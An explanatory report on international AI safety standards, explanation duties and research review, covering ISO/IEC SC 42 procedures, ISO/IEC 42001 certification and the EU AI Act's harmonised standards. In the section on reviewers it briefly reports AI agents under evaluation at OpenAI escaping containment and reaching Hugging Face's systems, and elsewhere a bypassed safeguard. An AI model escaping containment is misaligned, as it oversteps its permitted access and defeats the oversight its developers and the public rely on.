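# International safety standards, explainability requirements and research review for AI: existing institutions and gaps

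## What shared standards, explanation duties and research review are

AI governance means deciding what the builders and users of artificial intelligence may do, and enforcing those decisions. Much of it happens within single countries, but a small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models, and people use those models nearly everywhere. A rule in one country therefore does not protect people in the others, so governments and companies have tried to act together in three ways. They agree on common safety standards, so that a regulator in one country can interpret test results from another. They create explanation duties, which require an organisation to give reasons for what its AI system did, especially when the output determines a decision about a person. And they have outside reviewers examine AI research and, in the strongest version,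 let those reviewers block a project before it starts.

Some shared standards, explanation duties and research review already exist, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres described protections against AI risks as fragmented at a summit in Barbados in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He asked member states for a common framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Whether such a framework changes what any company does depends on the kind of rule it contains and on several steps after it is written.

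### One rule in four documents

The force of a safety requirement depends on the document that contains it, even when the wording is the same. One example is a requirement that developers test, before releasing a new AI model, whether it gives useful help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon.

If the requirement appears in a technical standard, it was written by a standards body's committee of engineers, company staff and officials, and a developer can ignore it without breaking the law. ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards bodies, define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi use this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, but they note that some scholars also count the rules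 of industry consortia as standards.

Put the same words into a law, and the author is a legislature or a regulator acting under its authority. Now a developer that skips the test risks a fine or a court order. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, the World Trade Organization's treaty on product rules, draws the line exactly here: compliance with a "technical regulation" is mandatory, compliance with a "standard" is not. (ISO and IEC's own vocabulary is looser and allows for mandatory standards, which is one reason people talk past each other on the subject.)

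The companies or governments that make a voluntary pledge usually help to write it. Breaking it damages their reputation but has few other consequences, unless a consumer-protection agency treats the broken promise as deception. Pledges and laws can also cover the same conduct. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) quotes the European Commission as saying that companies can choose whether to join its code of practice for labelling AI-generated content, but the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act bind them either way.

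A developer that needs a licence may not go ahead until an authority has looked at its test results and given permission, whereas under an ordinary law the authorities act afterwards if the developer broke the rule. The law gives the licensing authority the power to set conditions, and a developer that breaks them can lose its permission and have to stop. Operators of nuclear plants work under this arrangement.

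### From a written rule to changed behaviour

Four other steps connect the committee that drafts a rule to the engineer who runs a test: someone endorses the rule, a law or contract refers to it, someone checks compliance, and those who fail face consequences.

Endorsing a shared standard is the least demanding step. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to agree to its principles before they can sell in a market. The signatures alone create no obligation, and his proposal is an attempt to add one.

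Companies adopt some standards without outside pressure, such as a common railway gauge, because trains cannot run without one. Safety standards are different, as Roberts and Ziosi explain, because they deal with harms to other people. The company that follows the standard bears the cost while others get most of the benefit, so companies need outside pressure to follow it. A government can write the standard into law. It can also do as the EU does and give companies that follow certain European standards a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat them as meeting the legal requirements those standards cover. The trade treaty only encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, and its exceptions are wide enough that national rules still diverge.

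A large customer can also put pressure on suppliers by refusing to buy from those without a certificate. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI as it has in other industries, because companies in every sector buy the same general-purpose models and no single buyer has as much influence as a dominant retailer has over a clothing factory. Their interviewees described low take-up of international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, as one of the exceptions. Nobody can say precisely how low take-up is, because no public dataset records which organisations follow which standards.

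ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) classifies checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, the company examines itself. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser or a regulator acting for consumers. A third-party examiner must be independent of the provider and have no user's interest in the product. A check by a consultant whom the company hires and controls is still first-party. By the same test, an outside firm's evaluation of an AI model is a first-party check if the developer pays the firm and controls its work.

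The same document distinguishes testing, which measures some characteristic of the thing being tested, from an audit, which gathers evidence and compares it with requirements set beforehand. An auditor therefore needs requirements precise enough to tell whether they have been met. If a company has promised only "appropriate safeguards", an auditor cannot show that it broke the promise.

Independent certification bodies audit companies and issue certificates to those that meet a standard. National accreditation bodies confirm that the certifiers are competent. ISO writes standards but does not certify companies or accredit certifiers, as its *How to verify an accredited certification* explains. Countries with a mutual recognition agreement accept each other's results; without one, a company may have to repeat the process.

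The last link is a consequence for failing to comply, which standards bodies cannot impose. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* argues that a standard can define how an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) proves its identity and what records it must leave, but governments have to decide who must comply, who inspects and what the penalty is.

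A government can also impose a consequence without the rest of the chain. In June 2026, after a report that someone had bypassed a safeguard, the US government directed the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. According to Biometric Update, the episode raised questions about what evidence supported the order and how anyone could review it. With agreed tests and an agreed checker, both questions would have had answers.

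### Four meanings of "adopted"

A company said to have "adopted" a standard may have endorsed it, documented how it will follow it, put it into practice, or let an outsider check its compliance. Reports of progress often do not distinguish between these.

In a hypothetical case, the chief executive of a developer called Larkfield AI signs an international pledge in January to test new models for dangerous capabilities. In June the company publishes a thirty-page safety framework that lists five tests, sets a threshold for each, and creates a committee that can delay a release. Larkfield has now endorsed a commitment and documented how it will meet it. In November a competitor announces a new model, and Larkfield brings its own launch forward by three weeks. Staff run only two of the five tests, both on an earlier version of the model, and the committee never meets. Nobody outside the company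 finds out, because outsiders have no access to the test records. Larkfield still states on its website, truthfully, that it signed the pledge and has a framework, so a journalist counting adopters would include it.

Companies that sign voluntary commitments differ widely in how far they implement them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how far they had implemented the promises they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The best reached 83.3 per cent and the worst 13.3 per cent. On the commitment to help outsiders find and report flaws, the average was 34 per cent, and half of the companies scored zero. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* describes the risk of "symbolic compliance", in which signals of safety deliver little control.

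The four levels do not always come in order. A company can run careful tests without having signed anything, and an outside laboratory can test a model whose developer never published a framework. Even at the fourth level, a certificate covers only what the certifier examined. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation runs its processes, not whether a particular model will help with a biological weapon.

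### Explaining, understanding and disclosing

The central terms in explanation duties have no settled meaning, which is a problem even before anyone tries to enforce them. This matters, for example, when a bank uses an AI system to turn down a loan.

The bank is transparent if it discloses facts about the system, such as that an AI model scored the application, who built the model and what data it was trained on. Explainability is the extent to which someone can give the reasons for this refusal in a form that a particular person can use. The applicant might need to hear that two missed payments counted most, while an auditor who suspects discrimination needs much more detail. Interpretability, as many AI researchers use the word, means understanding the model's internal workings, so that an engineer could trace how the numbers inside it turned an application into a score.

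A bank can do any of these without the others. It can publish pages of documentation without telling the applicant why she was refused, or give her a clear, sensible reason that had nothing to do with the result. An explanation is faithful only if it reports what produced the output, and the applicant cannot tell a faithful explanation from a plausible one. A duty to explain therefore needs the same links as any other rule, including somebody equipped to check that explanations are faithful.

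Official documents divide up these words differently, and inconsistently. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards agency, transparency concerns "what happened" in a system, explainability concerns "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability concerns "why", including what the output means to the user. NIST's explainability is rather close to what many researchers call interpretability. An earlier draft by NIST (2021) tied transparency to whether the output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, and interpretability to whether people can use the output to make a meaningful decision. The agency is now revising the 2023 framework, so the wording may change again. For any legal duty, what a person must receive is a safer guide than which of the three words the drafters chose.

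Sometimes the person affected by a decision needs to know who is responsible for it. Guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, includes a "responsibility explanation", which covers who is accountable at each stage of a system's design and use, and whom to contact for a human review of the decision. An organisation can provide this explanation even if nobody understands the model.

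### Three things that reviewers can look at

"Review" is just as slippery, because reviewers may be reading studies, testing a model or judging a plan.

Research reviewers read published evidence and report what it establishes, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. For AI, the UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel of 40 experts (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Such a panel depends on its readers to act on its findings. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their containment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control of AI, but it had no power to require anything of OpenAI.

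Evaluators test finished models, usually shortly before release. Several governments have institutes for this work, and an international network of them, NAAIMES, develops common methods. A bad result can delay a release or lead the developer to add safeguards. But the model already poses risks by then. The developer's staff may be using it, thieves may copy it, and the testing itself can go wrong. Biometric Update notes that the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during tests, before the systems reached customers. A check just before release would have come too late to prevent them.

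A research review board examines a project even earlier, usually before it begins. Hospital ethics committees do this for medical trials. They read the plan and can approve it, require changes or refuse it, and a trial does not start without approval. A board for AI would review plans for, say, training a new model or running an experiment in which AI systems improve other AI systems. Reviewing at this stage would let the board prevent more than later reviewers could, but it would have less information. Roberts and Ziosi observe that some important properties of an AI system may appear only after people have begun to use it. This makes it hard to assess a finished model by testing it, and harder to assess one from a proposal alone.

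### Which international bodies can do what

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) divides international rulemaking into separate jobs: setting standards, helping people implement them, controlling inputs such as computer chips, and monitoring compliance through audits, certificates or licences. It found that ISO and IEC had begun setting standards, but that there was little oversight or certification. The controls on chips came from individual governments.

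Most of the tasks towards the end of that list still have no institution to do them. In September 2026, 22 leaders signed a call for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds, Biometric Update reports. The call did not include the power to refuse permission, and the United States and China did not sign it.

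The European Commission comes closest to having enforcement power, since the AI Act lets it demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself. Its powers cover models on the EU market, and it acts for 27 countries. In the table, "inspect" means a body can require access even when a developer is unwilling to give it, and "refuse permission" means it can stop work or a release in advance.

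| Body | Write rules | Test models | Report on evidence | Inspect | Refuse permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Yes, voluntary standards | No | Some technical reports | No | No |
| ITU (the UN's telecommunications agency) | Yes, voluntary standards | No | Some technical reports | No | No |
| CEN-CENELEC (European standards bodies) | Yes, including standards that support EU law | No | Some technical reports | No | No |
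| OECD | Principles and guidance, not binding | No | Yes | No | No |
| NAAIMES | Shared test methods only | Yes, through member institutes | Yes, on testing | No | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| UN General Assembly | Resolutions, not binding; can open treaty talks | No | No, but can commission reports | No | No |
| European Commission | Yes, under EU law | Yes, general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, within the EU | Not in advance; can order a general-purpose model off the EU market |

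## How international standards bodies write and certify AI standards

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, the committee that ISO and IEC run together for information technology. JTC 1 proposed SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, and the subcommittee first met in Beijing in April 2018. An archived copy of ISO's committee page from December 2020 lists six published documents and 31 participating member countries. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) gives the latest full count: 40 published documents, 61 active projects, 49 participating and 26 observing members, and more than 800 experts. Some of the 40 documents are technical reports, which describe a subject but set no requirements.

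### From proposal to publication

The members of SC 42 are countries, each represented by its national standards body, such as ANSI for the United States or BSI for the United Kingdom. Companies have no vote, but they send staff to the national committees that decide how each country votes and to the working groups that write the standards.

The recently reissued ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) set the rules for committee participation and voting. Participating members must vote on proposals, enquiry drafts and final drafts. A member that fails to vote and ignores a reminder becomes an observer. Observers receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings. Every national body in ISO or IEC may vote on enquiry drafts and final drafts, even if it has never joined the committee. Nobody may vote by proxy, the chair has no vote, and abstentions are not counted.

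ISO/IEC 42007, draft guidance for people who design certification schemes for AI systems, is partway through this procedure. A 38-page text, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), existed before members first voted formally, on whether to take up the work. Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP 25336* (2024), a catalogue entry for what is apparently the same document under an earlier number, dates the start of that vote to 2 July 2024. The project began on 14 November 2024, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 42007*, an entry from DIN, the German standards body.

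A joint working group of SC 42 and ISO's committee on conformity assessment drafted the text over the following year. The members' ballot on the committee draft opened on 20 November 2025, according to *ISO/IEC CD 42007* (2025) from ISS, the Serbian standards body. The revised text then went out as an enquiry draft to all national bodies, which also collect comments from the public. Public comments in Germany are due by 3 November 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026).

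As of early 2026, an enquiry draft passes if at least 75 per cent of the national bodies that vote approve it, and a final draft must meet the same threshold (ISO, 2026). If 40 countries vote, 11 can block a standard. Drafters therefore have good reason to settle objections before the vote, often by making a clause more general.

Roberts and Ziosi write that an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. The main AI documents have taken close to 36 months or longer. Meeting records from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) show that in October 2019 SC 42 set up a group to consider a management-system standard, and in October 2020 it approved the project. ISO and IEC published the standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, 38 months after approval. The impact assessment standard, 42005, took 37 months from the decision to hold a ballot, and the standard for auditors, 42006, took about 33. The guidance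 on explainability took almost five years.

Since 5 October 2026, ISO and IEC have applied a stricter timetable. A project lapses automatically if it isn't approved within 36 months, with one extension of up to 12 months for an international standard, according to a circular to ISO members (ISO, 2026). Committees can also shorten the proposal ballot from 12 weeks to eight. Until now, ISO committees have reviewed each published standard periodically. From May 2027, every standard will instead carry a "stability date" by which its committee must decide whether to confirm, amend, revise or withdraw it. The deadlines may end stalled projects sooner without making agreement easier.

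### Who attends, and who pays

ISO and IEC do not pay the experts who write their standards. Employers usually cover their time and travel, which favours organisations that can spare staff for years. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeats the 80-hour figure as fact, but it comes from that single remark, and neither source reports a measurement.

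Multinational companies have a further advantage because each country has one vote and, according to several interviewees, these companies place experts in more than one national committee. Companies are also prominent in China's national committee. At a recent meeting, Huawei reported on the work in SC 42 and Alibaba on internet standards for AI agents, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Artificial Intelligence April Updates* (2026). But interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI developers were largely absent because they had no tradition of standards work and little need for it.

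SC 42's formal membership is fairly broad by country. A third of its members are developing countries, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had worked in. Its leadership is narrower. Of the 15 working-group convenors in the 2025 business plan, 13 come from Europe, the United States, Japan and Australia, one from China and one from South Africa. The United States also provides the secretariat and the chair, Wael Diab, whose term runs to the end of 2027, according to ISO. The rules require both to set national positions aside, and the new edition encourages secretariats to look abroad for candidates.

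Organisers expected just over 35 of the 75 national member bodies to attend the April 2026 meeting in Singapore, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Roberts and Ziosi heard that delegations from the Global South are smaller and often abstain. Abstentions do not count, so the countries that vote decide the outcome. MLex reported that officials at the Singapore meeting called for more participation from emerging economies.

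Companies and rich countries therefore have much more capacity to shape the drafts, although each country's vote counts equally. It is hard to establish how much this changes the content of particular standards, because many standards bodies do not publish who proposed a standard or helped draft it. Outsiders who want to comment may have to buy the draft first; DIN sells the 42007 draft from 76.70 euros.

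Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and participants from the Global South, but money would not remove every difficulty. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, and others complained that people who joined late reopened points the group had nearly agreed on. Broader participation may be worth that delay, but it conflicts with the demand for faster standards.

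### What ITU, IEEE and NIST add

ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations as members. Its AI standards mainly cover machine learning in telecommunications networks, including the data formats and control points that let a 5G network use it. ITU has also set out test protocols for AI-driven medical software. ITU, ISO and IEC coordinate their work, and at a summit in Seoul they committed to a more inclusive standards community and to joint training with companies, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025).

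IEEE is a professional association of engineers. Its standard IEEE 7000 gives engineers a procedure for finding out which values matter to the people a system affects and tracing those values through the design. Another project, P3419, is meant to set criteria for evaluating large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.

NIST is a national agency, but people outside the United States also use its voluntary risk framework. It added a supplement on generative AI in 2024 and proposed another on critical infrastructure in April 2026, as OIML's *International Standards on AI* notes. NIST also publishes "zero drafts", early texts that outsiders can comment on before a standards body takes them up. This gives people who lack the resources to sit on committees some influence, though civil society interviewees doubted that it could replace full participation.

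### What the main documents ask for

Five ISO/IEC documents cover how an organisation manages AI and how outsiders check it.

| Document | Who uses it | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42001 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Roles, policy, risk processes, monitoring and improvement | Requirements, published 2023 |
| 23894 | The same organisations | How to find and manage AI risks over a system's life | Guidance, published 2023 |
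| 42005 | The same organisations | How to assess a system's effects on individuals, groups and society | Guidance, published 2025 |
| 42006 | Certification bodies | The competence and procedures needed to audit against 42001 | Requirements, published 2025 |
| 42007 | Designers of certification schemes | How to set up and run a scheme for AI systems | Draft guidance |

A company can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001 because it contains requirements. ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005 can help the company meet those requirements, but they contain advice, so an auditor cannot fail a company for departing from them. The two also differ in the harm they focus on. If a bank's AI model wrongly turns down applicants from one district, a risk assessment under 23894 might record possible fines and lost business, while an impact assessment under 42005 should record what happens to the people who cannot get a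 loan.

ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, according to SNV's *ISO/IEC 42006*. It exists because auditors who can check a quality manual may know little about training data or model testing. Certifiers had no published international rules specific to AI audits during the 19 months between the publication of ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006.

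Someone setting up a scheme to certify AI systems themselves, such as medical chatbots, could use the draft 42007 to decide what the scheme should cover and how to run it, but would still have to get the tests and pass marks from elsewhere.

### From the choice of scope to a certificate

Suppose a firm called Pellworth sells software that reads handwritten prescriptions and enters the dose into a pharmacy's computer. It wants a 42001 certificate because hospital customers have started asking for one.

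Pellworth first decides what the certificate will cover. It includes the prescription reader and leaves out a chatbot that answers customers' billing questions. It then adopts an AI policy, gives named managers responsibility for it, and sets criteria for acceptable risks. Staff assess the reader's risks and its effects on patients. They go through the controls in an annex to 42001, such as rules for data quality and recording incidents, and justify any they leave out. Before an outside auditor arrives, the firm audits itself and its senior managers review the results.

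Pellworth chooses and pays an accredited certification body, which audits it in two stages under ISO/IEC 17021-1. In the first stage, the auditors read the firm's documents and judge whether it is ready for the second, in which they check whether staff do what the documents describe. They might pick three recent updates to the reader, ask for the test results, and check whether the required manager approved each update before release.

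If the auditors find a serious breach of a requirement, Pellworth must correct it before it can get the certificate. For a minor breach, it needs only an acceptable plan to correct it. Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a full audit before renewal.

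A competitor, Orrin, sells the same kind of software and applies too. Both firms define a serious failure as a wrong dose that appears on the pharmacist's screen without a warning. Pellworth tolerates one in 10,000 prescriptions, while Orrin tolerates one in 100, reasoning that a pharmacist compares every entry with the paper original. Both firms can qualify, even though a hospital group that processes 20,000 prescriptions a day could see two such failures a day with Pellworth's software and 200 with Orrin's under these limits.

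The wording of 42001 allows this outcome. Clause 6.1 requires an organisation to establish criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, but the organisation chooses the criteria, and no clause sets a maximum failure rate. The auditors can still object if Orrin never considered what a wrong dose does to a patient, ignored a legal limit, or has no evidence that pharmacists make the comparison. But if Orrin has done this work, the standard contains no figure they could use to reject one in 100.

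The stricter firm can even get the worse audit report. If Pellworth measures one failure in 5,000 and does nothing about it, it has breached its own criteria and the auditors should record that. Orrin's software fails 33 times as often, at one in 150, but this is within Orrin's limit, so Orrin gets a clean report. A firm that expects an audit therefore has some reason to set itself a loose target.

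The drafters could hardly have chosen one number for everything from film recommendations to prescriptions. Certifying products instead of organisations is also difficult, because language models change constantly and a certificate might lose its value soon after the test. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees preferred organisational certificates for this reason. But those certificates don't show how often the software gets a dose wrong, so a hospital that wants that figure has to ask for it separately.

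### Tests and thresholds for frontier AI

Pellworth and Orrin at least know what failure they are trying to limit. A comparable standard for frontier AI would specify how to test whether a model can, for example, help someone build a biological weapon, and perhaps what result should stop its release. No published ISO/IEC, ITU or IEEE standard appears to do either.

In April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI with benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Enterprise Singapore called it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI systems. This is the best evidence that no earlier one existed, though it is indirect. The agency was promoting its own country's proposal, but it was also co-hosting the meeting of SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, and would probably have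 known of a rival standard. Because the proposal covers test methods, the finished standard may not define which results are unacceptable.

SC 42's published plans contain little more. One working group lists a "potential AGI related topic" among its ideas for five or more years ahead. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026) summarises a US survey of gaps in AI standards. The gaps it names include bias, the history of data and the way people interact with AI, but not dangerous capabilities. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities exist mainly in the developers' own safety frameworks.

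### Whether it is too early to standardise

Some of this absence may be sensible. A committee that standardises a poor test can leave companies stuck with it, because laws and contracts may refer to the test, certifiers train their staff to apply it, and a replacement needs another round of drafting and votes.

SC 42's document on unwanted bias illustrates the danger. The committee agreed to put the project to a ballot in October 2021 and published the document three years later. It covers systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number, such as a program that accepts or rejects job applicants. Researchers had well-developed methods for these systems. But by publication, many people were using language models, which write text for all sorts of purposes and can stereotype a group without deciding anything about an applicant. Roberts and Ziosi question how far the document applies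 to such models. Tests for dangerous capabilities are newer still, so a committee could easily make the same mistake with them.

They conclude that bodies such as ISO should standardise "trailing-edge" problems, meaning well-understood ones, and mostly at the level of processes and management. Industry consortia and government AI institutes would write the detailed tests and update them quickly. ISO does have faster routes, including one by which outside organisations submit their own specifications, but these are still slow next to AI development, and lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its preferred text through. (The rules of October 2026 replace that route with a new adoption process.)

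The argument against waiting is that companies already use a patchwork of unofficial frameworks, as ITU observes, and can pick whichever suits them. Some parts of testing are also more mature than others. Rules on which model version the testers used, how many attempts they made and who paid them would stay useful even if the test questions changed every month, because they would at least let a regulator compare two reports. On this view, SC 42 could standardise how to run and report a test and refer to an outside body for the current questions.

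This division of labour would need closer contact between the organisations than exists now. MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes AI benchmarks, has a formal liaison with SC 42. ISO's liaison list does not include any government AI safety institute or the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading AI developers, although staff from these organisations may attend meetings through national bodies.

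The reply is convincing for test procedures and reporting, where a standard could help soon, but weaker for thresholds. To set a threshold, a committee would need evidence that a given test score corresponds to a given danger, and then 75 per cent of the voting countries would have to accept the same level of risk. Until then, two developers could fully follow a standard for testing frontier models, get the same result, and disagree about whether to release the model, as they can with 42001.

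## How European standards become a route to legal compliance

Under the EU's AI Act, following certain European standards gives a company legal protection through a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that thinks the company has broken the rules must prove that it does not conform. Following an ISO standard does not give a company legal protection by itself.

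*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* describes how the Act takes this arrangement from product safety law, unlike the EU's data protection and platform laws. Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems, including software for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Such a system must, for example, reach an appropriate level of accuracy. An engineer cannot test against the word "appropriate", so a standard has to explain how to choose a level, measure it and record the result.

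### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process by sending a formal request to a recognised European standards body. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries. It issued the first request in 2023, before the Act became law, and replaced it in 2025 with an amended request, M/613. The requested standards cover ten subjects: risk management, data governance, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

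CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts join through their national standards bodies, much as they would at ISO, and write the drafts. In a reply to a complaint about AI standards, the European Commission reported that it had registered seven officials as observers on the committee. The officials explain the law and point out problems early, but do not draft standards or vote. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society.

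The normal procedure then resembles ISO's. The national bodies vote on an enquiry draft, the committee revises it, and the national bodies vote again on the final version.

Next, the Commission decides whether the standard does what it asked for. It uses its own staff to assess AI standards, although it can hire consultants. The staff's checklist calls for tests that other people can reproduce and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts then in progress and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

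If the assessment is favourable, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, and the presumption begins. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that an annex to the standard links to particular clauses. Governments and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

A standard remains voluntary after it is cited. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* notes that a provider (the Act's term for a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name) may interpret the Act for itself, but then it cannot rely on the presumption of conformity.

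### EN 18286, the first standard through

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to complete all these steps. Its enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), and the second vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records that the Commission cited the standard in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and that it took legal effect on 14 October.

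The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the presumption concerns Article 17 of the Act, which obliges providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The standard's enquiry draft had clauses on compliance strategy, testing, data, suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but Article 17 is about having procedures for these things. A recruitment company that follows the standard can presume that its procedures for managing data are adequate. The software it sells could still be unlawful, because the presumption does not cover whether its data are good enough for Article 10, the Act's rule on data quality, or whether the software is accurate enough for Article 15.

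In its request for standards, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. It also asks for a quality management standard, even though the quality management requirements are in Article 17, outside that range. A provider that wants to rely on the citation should have its lawyers read the current text of Article 40, which creates the presumption.

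For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, providers assess their own conformity before a product goes on sale (a first-party check), without an outside body. Providers of some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may do this only if they have applied harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise, including when neither is available, they must pay an outside body to assess the system.

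### The standards still in preparation

In October 2025, with the high-risk duties due to start the following August, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed to shorten their procedure. A standard could be published straight after a successful enquiry, without the second vote, and small groups of experts could finish the most delayed drafts before returning them to the wider committee. This saves months, but national bodies lose their last chance to vote against the revised text. CEN's catalogue records a second vote on EN 18286, so the committee did not skip that vote for every standard.

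The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is still a draft ("prEN" marks a European standard that is not yet final). CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that a version dated May 2026 went to the national bodies for enquiry. Slovenia's standards body issued CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging, and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, as drafts dated 1 July 2026. Providers do not appear to have a cited standard for data quality, robustness or human oversight yet either.

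EN 18286 took just under a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At the same speed, the risk management standard would reach the Official Journal around May 2027. That would be about seven months before the first high-risk duties now begin, which is not long for a company that has to change how it tests products. The standard could arrive sooner if the committee skips the second vote, or later because it has to cover substantive issues that a quality management standard can leave out.

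JTC 21 has not been especially slow by European norms. Standards take about six years to develop on average, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), and EN 18286 reached the Official Journal a little over three years after the Commission's first request. The legislators set a timetable that the standards system rarely meets.

### What happens when standards are late

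Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. A provider that follows these specifications also gets a presumption of conformity. In its reply to the complaint, the Commission said it was concerned about the delays but had no plans at that stage to use this power. It preferred to issue guidance, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

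Its caution is understandable, because the Commission would need engineers and sector experts to write detailed specifications, and many of the people it could ask already sit on JTC 21. However, a provider that follows guidance has a good argument in a dispute but no presumption of conformity that the authority would first have to rebut.

The EU instead extended the deadlines through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act from 27 July 2026. Duties for the listed sensitive uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts start on 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the recitals justify the extension by citing the late standards and delays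 in setting up national authorities.

Without the postponement, the duties would have taken effect ten weeks before the first standard gained legal force, while most of the others were still in draft. The Commission had proposed linking the starting dates to the availability of standards, but the legislators chose fixed dates, so the duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not JTC 21 has finished. This gives companies a firm date to plan for. It also means that companies with experts on the committee cannot postpone their own duties by prolonging the drafting, as they could have under the proposal.

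The new dates give providers that expect to struggle with the high-risk requirements a reason to release early and then change little. A high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act's high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. According to Legal 500, this test applies by type and model. A company could therefore launch a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and keep selling the same model without meeting the duties, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would have to meet all of them.

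### One product, two management systems

European standards bodies prefer to adopt international standards where they can. The Vienna Agreement allows CEN to adopt an ISO text in full or develop one jointly with ISO, so that a company can follow the same document in Paris and Tokyo. This has worked less well for the AI Act. In 2025, ISO and IEC refused to develop two of the AI standards in parallel with the European bodies, which removed the usual way of getting a single text from the start.

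The Commission had meanwhile assessed ISO/IEC 42001, the most obvious candidate for adoption, against Article 17 and found it unsuitable. In its view, the standard and the AI Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of a management system. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose which risks to accept, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and requires a quality management system to ensure that the provider complies with the law.

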